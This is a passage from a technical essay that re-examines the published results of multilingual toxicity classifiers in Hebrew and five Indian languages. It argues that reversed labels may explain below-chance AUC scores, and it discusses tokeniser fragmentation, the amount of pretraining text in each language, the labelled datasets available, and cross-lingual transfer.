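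The HASOC result counts against a difference in definitions as the explanation. If ShareChat's annotators had defined abuse in a way unrelated to other people's definitions, a model trained on MACD could not have classified three quarters of HASOC correctly. One of TextDetox's two Hindi sources was a project on hate speech and offensive content, which is what HASOC stands for, so the classifier probably learned from the same collection. It would be surprising if a model trained on MACD worked on HASOC but one trained on HASOC ranked MACD's comments in reverse.

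A superficial cue is harder to rule out for the direct scores. A classifier that can't interpret Kannada still outputs a score, which might depend on a comment's length, its punctuation or the few pieces of text the classifier recognises. If longer comments got lower scores and abusive comments tended to be longer, the AUC would fall below 0.5. All five Indian languages could show the same effect because their comments come from one website. Latin-script words are unlikely to be the cue, since Gupta and colleagues removed most mixed-language comments. Length is a better candidate because it largely survives translation. But after translation the classifiers can recognise the insults, and the effect of length would have to outweigh them in all four classifiers.

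The Hebrew scores may have a different explanation from the rest. Hamad and colleagues searched Twitter for words such as "terrorist" and "slaughter", so violent vocabulary is also common in their harmless tweets. Even Hebrew models struggle with this test. Two that they trained on Hebrew Facebook comments got 57% and 60% of the tweets right, and two trained on tweets from the same collection got 63% and 68%. A weak classifier could easily score near 0.5 here. But weakness alone does not easily explain a best score of 0.44 from so many translated combinations, and the same unusual classifier scores highest as in the Indian languages. All the combinations were tested on the same 500 tweets, however, so one unlucky sample could have lowered all their scores.

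Reversed labels are the simplest explanation for the results in the five Indian languages. A single mistake would account for the direct scores, the translated scores and the odd choice of winners, whereas the alternatives need at least two causes. This is unresolved, though, because the coding Bell and colleagues used is not documented. MACD and CitizenLab's classifier are both public, so anyone could settle the question by scoring the test comments and calculating the AUC with 0 as the code for abuse.

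### What would change if the labels were reversed

If the ranking is reversed, every corrected AUC would be 1 minus its published value. This gives the exact corrected score for direct classification in Hebrew and the four Dravidian languages, because only one classifier was run. Elsewhere, the published value was the highest of several scores, so subtracting it from 1 gives the lowest corrected score, and the best system would have scored at least that much.

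| Language | Direct classification | Best translated score |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 0.56 | at least 0.56 |
| Hindi | at least 0.54 | at least 0.56 |
| Telugu | 0.57 | at least 0.51 |
| Tamil | 0.58 | at least 0.56 |
| Kannada | 0.58 | at least 0.55 |
| Malayalam | 0.62 | at least 0.55 |

The finding that translation barely helps in these languages would then have no support. Translation beat direct classification in 13 languages, including Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu. Correcting only the published pairs of scores would turn those four into losses for translation. But that comparison would be unfair to translation because it uses the weakest translated combination, and the best one might still win easily. Outside the six languages, translation won in nine of ten, so the main recommendation of Bell and colleagues doesn't depend on the doubtful scores.

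Correcting the labels changes some of their other findings. They report that translation helps more in languages with plenty of web text, comparing toxic-bert on translated comments with CitizenLab's classifier on the originals. The six languages are at the poorly resourced end of that trend, and reversing their labels turns each gain from translation into a loss and each loss into a gain. In Hindi, toxic-bert scored at most 0.44 on translations, against 0.46 for direct classification. With the labels reversed, toxic-bert scores at least 0.56 and direct classification 0.54, so translation does better.

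Reversed labels would affect the comparison with large language models even more. Bell and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to label translated comments as toxic or not, and found that toxic-bert was more accurate in six of seven low-resource languages. The seven languages with the least web text in their data are Amharic and the six discussed here. If those are the seven they meant, reversed labels would turn at least five of toxic-bert's six wins into losses, because a system that agrees more often with reversed labels is wrong more often.

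Direct classification would remain poor in any case. CitizenLab's classifier would have an AUC between 0.56 and 0.62 in Hebrew and the Dravidian languages, still below its 0.64 in Ukrainian and 0.81 in Russian. Even in Malayalam, where the AUC would be 0.62, it would put 38 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order.

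## Does the tokeniser destroy the text?

If the published scores come from reversed labels, CitizenLab's classifier still ranks comments in Hebrew and the Dravidian languages poorly, with a corrected AUC of at most 0.62. One possible reason is that the tokeniser damages the comments before they reach the encoder. It can replace a word with a marker for unknown text, delete some of its characters, or cut it into many short pieces. The first two permanently remove information. The pieces of a cut word still spell it, but the encoder may find them harder to interpret.

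### How a tokeniser gets its vocabulary

BERT, mBERT and DistilBERT-multilingual use WordPiece, which builds a vocabulary from the single characters in the training text. It repeatedly joins two neighbouring pieces into a longer one, choosing the pair that most raises the probability of the text, until the vocabulary reaches a size set by the developers. mBERT's vocabulary has 119,547 pieces, as Judit Ács notes in *Exploring BERT's Vocabulary* (2019). Byte-pair encoding (BPE), a similar method, joins the most frequent pair instead.

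XLM-R's vocabulary comes from SentencePiece, a program that treats the space as another character and so doesn't need text already split into words. SentencePiece can build BPE vocabularies, but XLM-R uses its Unigram method. Instead of adding pieces as BPE does, Unigram starts with a very large set of candidates, estimates a probability for each, and discards those that matter least for predicting the text. To split a new word, it picks the split whose pieces have the highest product of probabilities. Suppose *un* has probability 0.01, *friendly* 0.001, *unfriend* 0.0001 and *ly* 0.02. Then *un* + *friendly* scores 0.00001 and *unfriend* + *ly* scores 0.000002, so Unigram chooses *un* + *friendly*.

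With either method, a string of letters becomes a piece only if it is common in the training text. In a text that is mostly in Latin script, few Tamil words are common enough, so Tamil gets single letters and short strings while English gets whole words. Google softened this effect in mBERT by raising each language's share of the text to the power 0.7. If one language has 100 times as much text as another, this cuts the gap to about 25 times. Khanuja, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *MuRIL*, went further for Indian languages. They multiplied the Wikipedia text of a language with $n_i$ words by

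$$m_i = \left(\frac{n_{\max}}{n_i}\right)^{0.7}$$

where $n_{\max}$ is the word count of the largest language. The same hundredfold gap then shrinks to about fourfold. MuRIL also has 197,285 pieces for 17 languages, or about 11,600 per language, while mBERT has about 1,150 for each of its 104.

In the same 2019 work on mBERT's vocabulary, Ács found that the tokeniser works better on languages in Latin script, particularly English.

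### Words in English, Hindi and Tamil

WordPiece splits a word from left to right and always takes the longest piece that matches. In an example sentence from Google's BERT documentation, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), English BERT keeps *jumped* and *basket* whole but splits the rare name *Philammon* into *phil*, *am* and *mon*.

*BERT WordPiece Tokenizer*, a question on Hugging Face's forum, shows how mBERT's tokeniser splits a Hindi sentence about post office jobs. The seven Hindi words in the sentence become 12 pieces. Common words such as में ("in") stay whole, but the tokeniser splits the five characters of पोस्ट, the English word *post* in Devanagari, into प (*p*), the vowel sign ो (*o*) and स्ट (*st*). At each step it takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the next characters, and it has no piece longer than प that matches the start of पोस्ट.

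Tamil can fare much worse. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper about a language model built mainly for Tamil, describes a flaw in the tokeniser of Qwen2, a family of language models from Alibaba. The tokeniser splits text into words before it looks for pieces in its vocabulary, and it counts only letters as parts of a word. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, classes Tamil vowel signs as combining marks rather than letters, so this first step breaks the word தமிழ் ("Tamil") into தம, ிழ and ். On the paper's samples, Qwen2.5 uses 9.4 pieces per Tamil word, against about 1.6 for the paper's own tokeniser. The paper did not measure how much of this gap comes from the splitting rule.

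None of the eight classifiers uses Qwen's tokeniser. mBERT's tokeniser splits text at spaces and punctuation, so it cuts a word at its vowel signs only if the vocabulary lacks a longer piece.

### Unknown characters

WordPiece can't represent a character that is missing from its vocabulary. If it can't match some part of a word, it replaces the whole word with a single marker for unknown text, so the encoder receives the same token for an insult and a greeting when both are replaced.

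Gorman and Pinter (2024), in *Døñ't Tòuch Mý Dïąçrıtīcs*, removed the vowel marks from an Arabic religious verse and ran it through mBERT's tokeniser, which replaced three words with "unknown" markers. Exactly three words in the verse begin with ٱ, a form of the letter alif that appears mainly in the Qur'an, so mBERT's vocabulary probably lacks that letter.

A low number of pieces can be a bad sign. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares how many pieces tokenisers use for the same sentences in different languages. The tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-2 uses 19 times as many pieces for Shan, a language of Myanmar, as for English, while mBERT's uses fewer than half as many for Shan as for English. mBERT's pretraining did not include Shan, so its tokeniser has probably replaced most of the words with unknown markers.

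The tokeniser is unlikely to destroy text often in the six languages, because mBERT's vocabulary was built from text that included all of them. Emojis are a more likely problem. If an emoji missing from the vocabulary is attached directly to a word, WordPiece discards the word as well, while SentencePiece loses only the emoji. Gupta and colleagues kept emojis in MACD and note that many comments do not separate words with ordinary spaces, so WordPiece may discard a few insults this way.

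### Fragmentation

Researchers usually measure fragmentation by fertility, the average number of pieces per word. A value of 1 means every word stays whole. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports fertility for a language model's tokeniser before and after its developers added pieces for Indian languages. *BHARATI* (2026) reports it for a tokeniser designed for Indian languages from the start.

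| Language | *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*: before | After | *BHARATI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 2.05 | 1.66 | 1.04 |
| Tamil | 3.77 | 2.29 | 2.62 |
| Kannada | 3.86 | 2.34 | 1.94 |
| Telugu | 3.96 | 2.37 | 1.87 |
| Malayalam | 4.97 | 2.77 | 2.29 |

The *BHARATI* figures come from different text, so only the two middle columns are directly comparable. Hindi has the fewest pieces per word in every column. The Dravidian languages add strings of suffixes to a stem, which makes their words longer and individual word forms rarer.

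Tokenisers with almost no vocabulary for a script do far worse. The least efficient ones in *BHARATI* need 23.9 pieces per Tamil word. Many language models fall back on bytes, the units computers store text in, when they have no suitable piece. The usual encoding uses one byte for an English letter, two for a Hebrew one and three for a Tamil one, so an eight-character Tamil word cut into single bytes would take 24 pieces.

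For Hebrew, Gorman and Pinter give token counts for one eight-word sentence. When it is written without vowel points, as Hebrew normally is, mBERT splits it into 20 pieces and XLM-R into 17. That is between 2 and 2.5 pieces per word, close to the Hindi figure in the first column. One sentence is very little evidence, but it doesn't suggest severe fragmentation.

mBERT's tokeniser is the one that matters most here, because CitizenLab's classifier uses the same vocabulary. Khanuja and colleagues found that it splits Indian words into more pieces than MuRIL's does, and blame the small number of Indian pieces in its vocabulary. *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind* (2022) found that the tokeniser of IndicBERT, another encoder for Indian languages, produces fewer pieces than those of mBERT, XLM-R and MuRIL.

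The apparent link between fragmentation and low scores can't count as evidence until someone has checked whether the labels are reversed. With the labels as they are, Hindi has the fewest pieces per word and the highest AUC of the five Indian languages (0.46) for CitizenLab's classifier, Malayalam has the most pieces and the lowest AUC (0.38), and the other three fall in between on both. If the labels are reversed, Malayalam has the highest corrected AUC (0.62) and Hindi the lowest (0.54), so more fragmentation would go with better ranking. Even with checked labels, the pattern would cover only five languages, with piece counts from a different tokeniser.

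### Deleted vowel signs

Google released BERT in a "cased" version, which keeps capital letters and accents, and an "uncased" version, which converts text to lower case and, as *Smaller BERT Models* confirms, strips accent markers. According to Hugging Face's tokeniser documentation, *Normalizers*, accent stripping follows the lower-case setting unless the user chooses otherwise. Apache OpenNLP's *Package opennlp.tools.tokenize* describes the same default in another implementation.

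*Why Google Bert's tokenizer can get muddled sounds*, a note by nishio, reproduces the tokeniser function that separates each character from its marks and then deletes everything Unicode classes as a "nonspacing mark". That class contains accents, but also many vowel signs in Indian scripts. Deleting these marks usually does little harm in French or Spanish, but it can change the word in Hindi. In Devanagari, कु (*ku*) loses its vowel sign and becomes क (*ka*). The sign in कि (*ki*) takes up its own space, so it belongs to a different class and is not deleted.

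The forum question shows the effect on real Hindi text. Uncased mBERT turns अपने ("one's own") into अपन and में ("in") into म, and it deletes the sign that joins the consonants in पोस्ट ("post"). Tamil loses the dot that cancels a consonant's built-in vowel. Hebrew would lose only its optional vowel points.

Google recognised that these marks can carry meaning, but at first judged that a smaller vocabulary was worth the loss. In November 2018 it released a cased multilingual model that leaves the input unchanged, and recommended it particularly for non-Latin alphabets.

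CitizenLab's classifier, *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-toxicity*, uses this safer version, as its name indicates. The two multilingual XLM-R classifiers don't use BERT's tokeniser at all. Toxic-bert is built on uncased English BERT, but in *Translate, then Detect* it scored only English translations, which contain no Indian vowel signs. Deleted vowel signs therefore can't explain any of the low scores, but they remain a risk for anyone who builds a Hindi classifier on an uncased model. The fault also occurs outside BERT. *What is lost in Normalization?* (2024) found that the text clean-up supplied with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, replaces Hindi and Tamil vowel signs with spaces.

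Leaving text unchanged also causes problems, though smaller ones. Unicode can encode the Hindi letter ढ़ as one character or as a letter plus a dot. The two look identical on screen, but a tokeniser may split them differently. When Gorman and Pinter converted all such characters in a Hindi dataset to one form, the score of a program that analyses sentence structure rose from 87.09% to 87.38%. Hindi speakers also spell some words in more than one way, such as अन्दर and अंदर for "inside". *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (2025) estimates that standardising such variants changes up to 6% of the distinct words in a widely used dataset. Neither effect looks large enough to push a good classifier close to chance.

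### Does fragmentation lower accuracy?

Several studies find that models do worse in languages whose words are split into more tokens. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) summarises an influential study by Rust and colleagues (2021), which found that performance in a language rises with its share of the pretraining data, and that fertility (the average number of tokens per word) serves as a proxy for that share. The effect of splitting is therefore hard to isolate, because a language with little pretraining text gets both a poor vocabulary and a poorly trained encoder.

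The gains from MuRIL are ambiguous for the same reason. After fine-tuning on English examples only, it averaged 68.6% on Indian-language tests, against 59.1% for mBERT. Khanuja and colleagues attribute much of the gain to its vocabulary, but they also pretrained it on more Indian text and on pairs of translated documents. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026), a review, describes work that attributes part-of-speech labelling errors in MuRIL and XLM-R to excessive splitting of words. Limisiewicz, Balhar and Mareček (2023), in *Tokenization Impacts Multilingual Language Modeling*, also found that the number of pieces a vocabulary has for a language matters for word-level tasks. But toxicity is a judgement about a whole comment, so a classifier may misread several words and still classify the comment correctly.

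Experiments that compare tokenisers directly give better evidence of a causal effect. *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (2025) compares them on five Hindi tasks. The table shows accuracy on the two that involve judging reviews, which are the closest to toxicity detection. The BPE and Unigram vocabularies each have 50,277 pieces.

| Tokeniser | Film reviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
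| BPE | 44.5% | 62.1% |
| Single characters | 48.0% | 67.1% |
| Unigram | 62.3% | 77.1% |

The choice of tokeniser clearly matters, with a gap of 15 to 18 percentage points between BPE and Unigram. But the number of pieces can't fully explain the gap. Splitting text into single characters produces the most pieces of any method in this comparison, yet it beat BPE on four of the five tasks. Where the cuts fall probably matters too, such as whether they separate a stem from its ending. In a University of Alberta thesis, Shahriar pretrained BERT models for Hindi and Bengali and similarly found that both Unigram and single characters worked better than WordPiece.

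These experiments trained and tested models in the same language, so they don't show how much a tokeniser affects a classifier that is trained on English comments and scores Tamil ones.

### Misspelled insults and models without a vocabulary

People often disguise insults to get past filters, for example by writing *id1ot* for *idiot*. Changing one character can turn a familiar piece into several unrelated ones. Gupta and colleagues also found misspelled profanity in MACD, some of it deliberate. They argue that models that split words into pieces handle misspellings better than models that count whole words, because parts of the misspelled word still match. Dan and colleagues nevertheless describe tokenisers that split words this way as brittle when users misspell words or mix scripts, and see this as a reason to try models that process characters or bytes directly.

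The two simplest designs are CANINE, which reads single Unicode characters, and ByT5, which reads single bytes. According to *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages*, they remove the differences in fragmentation but make inputs much longer. ByT5 only partly removes these differences for Indian scripts, which need three bytes per character where English needs one.

*Charformer* (2021) introduced a compromise that learns how to group bytes during training. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, adapted it for Jigsaw's toxicity scoring service. At each position in the text, the model

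1. forms blocks of one, two, three and four bytes, and computes a vector for each;
2. gives each block a score, and uses softmax to turn the scores into weights;
3. adds up the block vectors according to these weights;
4. averages neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence.

The result goes into an ordinary encoder. Training adjusts the scores along with the other weights, so the grouping can adapt to the task. A block of four bytes holds four English letters but only one character in an Indian script, so more of the assembly of Hindi or Tamil words happens in later layers.

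Lees and colleagues tested the model on real comments in 12 languages, including Hindi written in Latin letters. The mBERT in the table is a version they pretrained on comments, with a vocabulary of 200,000 pieces. mT5 is a multilingual model from Google with an ordinary vocabulary.

| Model | Weights | Average AUC | AUC, Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, pretrained on comments | 235 million | 0.840 | 0.832 |
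| mT5 (base) | 278 million | 0.906 | 0.967 |
| Charformer (small) | 102 million | 0.910 | 0.954 |
| Charformer (large) | 268 million | 0.919 | 0.968 |

Both Charformer models beat mBERT by a wide margin, but mT5 comes close to them despite its fixed vocabulary. How a model is built and pretrained seems to matter at least as much as whether it has a tokeniser.

Reading bytes helps more with disguised words. Lees and colleagues replaced up to half of the letters in English comments with lookalikes such as *4* or *@* for *a*. The models performed about equally on the original text, but Charformer, which reads bytes, did best at every level of disguise. When they fine-tuned the models on comments with 30% of the letters replaced, Charformer reached an AUC of 0.860 and the small version of mT5 reached 0.845.

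Jigsaw put the larger model into service in December 2021 to support ten new languages in Perspective, which websites use to score comments. Jigsaw has announced that it will end Perspective after 2026. The model's main training languages include Hindi, in both Devanagari and Latin letters, but not Hebrew or any Dravidian language. Its results therefore do not show whether a byte-level model trained on English comments could recognise abuse in Tamil.

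### Training on MACD with mBERT's vocabulary

After fine-tuning on labelled comments in the same language, mBERT classifies 84 to 89% of MACD's test comments correctly, which it could not do if its tokeniser destroyed the signs of abuse. CitizenLab's classifier has the same vocabulary, so the pieces it receives must contain enough information to detect most of the abuse in all five Indian languages.

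Splitting words into fewer pieces also helps little in this setting. MuRIL splits Indian words less than mBERT does and was pretrained on more Indian text, yet it beats mBERT by at most 1.4 percentage points in any of the five languages. Nobody has published the same test with mBERT on the Hebrew tweets, but mBERT's tokeniser splits Hebrew only moderately in Gorman and Pinter's example.

Fragmentation could still make it harder for a classifier to apply what it learned from English to other languages. A common English insult is often a single piece, so fine-tuning on Jigsaw comments can adjust its vector directly. A Tamil insult may consist of several short pieces that also occur in hundreds of harmless words. The encoder has to combine these into a representation similar to that of the English insult, without any labelled Tamil examples to correct it, and DistilBERT-multilingual has only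 six layers to do this. Fine-tuning on MACD supplies those examples, so the high scores it produces don't rule out this problem. To measure it, researchers could pretrain two encoders on the same text with different tokenisers, fine-tune both on the Jigsaw data, and compare their AUC on MACD.

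## How much of each language did the models see?

The encoder in CitizenLab's classifier was pretrained on some text in each of the six languages but, as far as the classifier's documentation shows, the classifier was not trained on labelled comments in any of them.

### Amounts of pretraining text

The table compares three collections. The Wikipedia sizes come from *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?* (Wu and Dredze, 2020), which groups mBERT's languages by the size of their compressed Wikipedia archives. CC-100 is the filtered web text that Conneau and colleagues collected for XLM-R, and its tokens are roughly words. The last column has the FineWeb2 document counts that *Translate, then Detect* uses to measure a language's resources.

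| Language | Wikipedia archive (mBERT) | CC-100 (XLM-R) | CC-100 tokens | FineWeb2 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.5 GB | 300.8 GiB | 55.6 billion | not included |
| Russian | 2.8–5.7 GB | 278.0 GiB | 23.4 billion | 605.5 million |
| Arabic | 0.7–1.4 GB | 28.0 GiB | 2.9 billion | 57.8 million |
| Hebrew | 0.35–0.7 GB | 31.6 GiB | 3.4 billion | 13.6 million |
| Hindi | 0.09–0.18 GB | 20.2 GiB | 1.7 billion | 20.6 million |
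| Tamil | 0.09–0.18 GB | 12.2 GiB | 595 million | 5.5 million |
| Malayalam | 0.09–0.18 GB | 7.6 GiB | 313 million | 3.4 million |
| Telugu | 0.09–0.18 GB | 4.7 GiB | 249 million | 2.8 million |
| Kannada | 0.04–0.09 GB | 3.3 GiB | 169 million | 2.3 million |

The Wikipedia column matters most here because CitizenLab's classifier uses a smaller copy of mBERT, which was trained on Wikipedia. English Wikipedia is at least 175 times the size of Kannada Wikipedia. XLM-R was trained on far more text overall. *Multilingual Data Stats* (2020) puts mBERT's Wikipedias at about 80 GB uncompressed and XLM-R's CC-100 at about 2.4 TB.

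FineWeb2 appeared years after both encoders, so its counts measure how much web text exists in a language, not what these models were trained on. The difference matters for Hebrew, which has fewer FineWeb2 documents than Hindi but at least twice as much Wikipedia text and about 50% more CC-100 text. File sizes also overstate the amount of text in the Indian languages, whose letters take three bytes each. CC-100 has almost as many gigabytes of Hindi as of Turkish, but only 63% as many tokens.

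Developers can narrow these gaps by sampling small languages more often. Google applied the same exponent of 0.7 to mBERT's pretraining text as to its vocabulary, which reduces a 200-fold gap to 41-fold. Conneau and colleagues used 0.3 for XLM-R, which would reduce it to fivefold. But sampling more often only repeats the same Kannada articles, without adding new words. Conneau and colleagues found that a BERT model usually needs at least a few hundred megabytes of text to learn a language. Kannada Wikipedia was probably close to that minimum, while the Kannada part of CC-100 is well above it.

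### Why this text contains little abuse

Google built mBERT's pretraining data from the whole of each included language's Wikipedia, except the user and talk pages. Talk pages are where people argue with each other, and Jigsaw's first labelled comments came from them. The articles are formal and rarely address anyone as "you", and insults appear in them mostly when an article quotes or discusses one.

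CC-100 comes from the open web, which includes forums and comment sections, but its filter probably removed many of them. *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?* (2024) describes how the filter removes duplicate paragraphs, identifies the language, and scores each paragraph by its perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts it. Because that model was trained on Wikipedia, a comment full of slang and misspellings gets a high perplexity and is more likely to be removed.

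CC-100 also has little text in Indian languages written in Latin letters, though many people write them that way online. It contains 0.5 GiB of romanized Hindi and 0.3 GiB each of romanized Tamil and Telugu, and lists no romanized Kannada or Malayalam.

Even the size of a language's Wikipedia can be a misleading measure of how much good text it contains. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) documents quality problems across Wikipedia's language editions and argues for judging text quality separately for each language and task.

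English pretraining data also contains little abuse, though. BERT learned from Wikipedia and books, and classifiers built on it still work well on English comments because the Jigsaw training data contains insults. CitizenLab's classifier has no comparable training data for Tamil insults that are rare in Wikipedia. Pretraining on social-media comments would be one way to expose the model to them without labels.

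### Does less text lead to worse performance?

Wu and Dredze tested this for mBERT on 99 languages. They fine-tuned it in each language to find the names of people, places and organisations, and compared it with an older system that didn't use BERT. mBERT did about as well or better in most languages, but fell behind in the 30% with the smallest Wikipedias. In the very smallest, it was more than 10 points worse. The F1 scores for the six languages were:

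| Language | Older system | mBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 79.0 | 87.4 |
| Hindi | 86.9 | 90.9 |
| Tamil | 77.9 | 87.8 |
| Malayalam | 82.4 | 86.0 |
| Telugu | 80.5 | 80.0 |
| Kannada | 60.1 | 53.5 |

Kannada has the lowest mBERT score of all 99 languages. Its small Wikipedia may not be the reason, because the labelled examples also came from Wikipedia, and languages with little pretraining text tended to have few labels too. Wu and Dredze used regression to separate the two factors. When they considered each factor alone, F1 was 3.5 points higher for each doubling of labelled data and 1.5 points higher for each doubling of Wikipedia. When they included both in the same model, each doubling of labelled data was still associated with a 2.9-point higher F1, but the coefficient for Wikipedia became negative. They caution that these correlations can't show what causes the poor results.

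Wu and Dredze also ran a more controlled experiment to test whether sharing a model with a hundred other languages hurts performance on small ones. They pretrained separate BERT models on Latvian, Afrikaans, Mongolian and Yoruba, and these did worse than mBERT on nearly every task. The best Mongolian-only model reached an F1 of 58.9 at recognizing names, against 64.7 for mBERT and 76.4 for the older system. Adding a related language to the training data, such as Dutch for Afrikaans, helped somewhat. They conclude that the small languages have too little text, or that BERT learns too inefficiently from it.

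Accuracy can fall when many languages share the same weights. Conneau and colleagues found that going from 7 to 100 languages lowered average accuracy on XNLI, a sentence-inference test, from 71.8% to 67.7%. Accuracy on languages with little training data rose at first as more languages were added, then fell. The problem was worse in small models, so it may affect DistilBERT-multilingual, which has six layers and covers 104 languages.

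More recently, *Goldfish* (2024) also found that large multilingual models predict text poorly in languages with little data. The paper introduces small single-language models for 350 languages, which are often better at predicting text and at grammar but score around chance on reasoning tests. Better knowledge of a language's words and grammar therefore doesn't guarantee better judgement about what a text means.

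For toxicity, labelled examples can make up for much of the missing pretraining text. mBERT has its worst name-finding score in Kannada, yet after fine-tuning on similar comments it classifies at least 84% of MACD's Kannada comments correctly. A few familiar insults may be enough to recognise an abusive comment, whereas finding a name requires picking out the exact words.

### Which languages have labelled comments?

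Many of the best-known public datasets leave out all or most of the six languages. Dan and colleagues' survey lists the main ones. OffensEval, a series of competitions on offensive language, covered English in 2019 and Arabic, Danish, English, Greek and Turkish in 2020. The table adds the datasets that cover at least one of the six, and three moderation tools.

| Dataset or tool | Which of the six it covers |
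|---|---|
| Jigsaw competitions | None |
| OffensEval (2019 and 2020) | None |
| TextDetox (2024) | Hindi |
| MACD | Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil, Telugu |
| SinaLab's Hebrew corpus | Hebrew |
| Perspective | Hindi |
| Llama Guard 3 | Hindi |
| UnityAI-Guard | Hindi, Tamil, Telugu |

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw trained Perspective, its comment-scoring service, on 38 million records. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists 18 language options, including Arabic, Russian, Hindi and Hinglish, but not Hebrew or any Dravidian language. Jigsaw is closing the service, so these gaps will remain.

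The languages a toxicity classifier covers also affect the training of other models. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to remove toxic text from pretraining data. This filtering reduces the abuse in the training data for languages Perspective covers, but for other languages developers have to find another filter or leave the abuse in.

Beniwal, Venkat and colleagues (2025) note in *UnityAI-Guard* that Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for detecting unsafe prompts and replies, supports eight languages, of which only Hindi is Indian. To fill this gap, they collected 888,127 training texts in seven languages, including about 72,000 in Hindi, 158,000 in Telugu and 200,000 in Tamil, but none in Kannada or Malayalam. Two native speakers per language checked the test sets, which have 5,000 texts each.

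After fine-tuning on this data, the uncased version of mBERT, which deletes many vowel signs, reached an F1 of 82.5% in Hindi, 87.9% in Telugu and 81.8% in Tamil. These scores may overstate how well the model detects toxicity, because Beniwal and colleagues automatically labelled texts containing certain words as toxic, and a model can learn such a word list. The F1 of 99.8% in Gujarati suggests that something in the Gujarati data reveals the labels.

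Aya Expanse, a Cohere language model with 8 billion weights, officially supports Hindi but not Telugu or Tamil. Without fine-tuning, it classified 72% of the Hindi texts correctly, 58% of the Telugu and 40% of the Tamil; guessing would get about 50%. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 87%, 88% and 80%, so labelled examples helped most in the languages where the model had been least accurate.

The Tamil result is odd because it is worse than guessing. Half of the test texts are toxic, but only 30% of the texts Aya Expanse flagged were toxic, and only 5% of those flagged by a smaller Llama model. These results come from a different test set than MACD, so they are some evidence that outside models really can rank toxic Tamil texts below non-toxic ones. But a coding error is possible here too, and fine-tuning would hide it, as with MACD.

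Labelled comments exist for all six languages, though there are far fewer than in English. Most of the classifiers in *Translate, then Detect* were not trained on them.

### What "supports 102 languages" means

Bell and colleagues count 102 languages for CitizenLab's classifier, the same as the number of Wikipedias that *BERT multilingual base model (uncased)* lists for that encoder's pretraining. CitizenLab's classifier uses the cased version, to which Google added Thai and Mongolian. The label "multilingual" easily carries over from an encoder to everything built on it, since a classifier's name often includes the encoder's.

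Training on labeled examples in the target language makes a large difference, even with a small encoder. *distilbert multilingual toxicity classifier* describes a DistilBERT model fine-tuned on TextDetox's multilingual data. Its F1 is 0.92 on held-out Hindi texts from the same dataset. It reaches 0.92 in Tatar but only 0.65 in Armenian, although Armenian Wikipedia is at least twice as large as Tatar Wikipedia. The difficulty of each dataset may matter more here than the amount of pretraining text.

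### Do the toxicity scores follow the amount of text?

If scarce pretraining text caused the low scores, scores should be lower for languages with smaller Wikipedias. The table shows this for the 13 languages in which CitizenLab's classifier had the best direct score. The last column gives the AUC for the six doubtful cases if their labels were reversed.

| Wikipedia archive | Published AUC | AUC if labels were reversed |
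|---|---|---|
| 2.8–5.7 GB | Russian 0.81, French 0.79, German 0.67 | |
| 1.4–2.8 GB | Italian 0.78 | |
| 0.7–1.4 GB | Ukrainian 0.64 | |
| 0.35–0.7 GB | Turkish 0.75, Hebrew 0.44 | Hebrew 0.56 |
| 0.18–0.35 GB | Thai 0.57 | |
| 0.09–0.18 GB | Hindi 0.46, Telugu 0.43, Tamil 0.42, Malayalam 0.38 | Hindi 0.54, Telugu 0.57, Tamil 0.58, Malayalam 0.62 |
| 0.04–0.09 GB | Kannada 0.42 | Kannada 0.58 |

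Languages with more text tend to score higher, whether or not the labels are reversed. Every language with more than 0.7 GB scores at least 0.64, and every language with less than 0.35 GB scores at most 0.62. This fits the idea that the encoder learned too little of the languages with less text. But most of the languages at the top are European, and the French, Italian and Turkish comments come from Jigsaw, so the trend could have other causes. Hebrew and Turkish also score very differently despite being in the same size band.

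Among the six languages, the amount of text explains very little of the difference in scores. Hindi has more text than Tamil in CC-100 and FineWeb2 but scores only slightly higher. Malayalam has more than Telugu or Kannada but scores lowest. The rank correlation between the number of FineWeb2 documents and published AUC is 0.64. Reversing the labels changes it to −0.64 and gives Hindi, which has the most documents, the lowest score. With only six languages, either correlation could easily be due to chance.

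TextDetox's classifier was trained on the same number of labelled texts in Arabic and Hindi, yet it scored far higher in Arabic. The amount of pretraining text can't plausibly explain that gap either, since the classifier's encoder, XLM-R, was pretrained on similar amounts of Arabic (28.0 GiB) and Hindi (20.2 GiB).

A shortage of Tamil or Kannada text in the encoder's training data also can't explain the low scores after translation, because the classifier's input is then in English. A translation system trained on little Kannada could lose some of the abuse, but GPT-4o's Hindi translations are unlikely to be that poor.

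## Can what is learned from English carry over to these languages?

CitizenLab's classifier was apparently trained without labelled Tamil comments, so it has to rank comments in Tamil by applying what it learned from labelled English ones.

### Why a boundary learned in English may not fit another language

The output layer multiplies each number in a comment's vector by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction, and a comment's score depends only on how far along that direction its vector lies. Fine-tuning on English comments finds a direction along which toxic comments lie further out than harmless ones. The classifier works in Tamil only if toxic Tamil comments also lie further along that direction than harmless ones. Researchers call two languages aligned when texts with the same meaning have similar vectors.

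Suppose each vector has two numbers instead of 768, and a classifier trained on English uses the first number as its score.

| Language | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (3, 1), (4, 2), (5, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) | 1.00 |
| Language A | (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) | (−3, 1), (−2, 2), (−1, 1) | 1.00 |
| Language B | (1, 3), (2, 4), (1, 5) | (1, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) | 0.50 |

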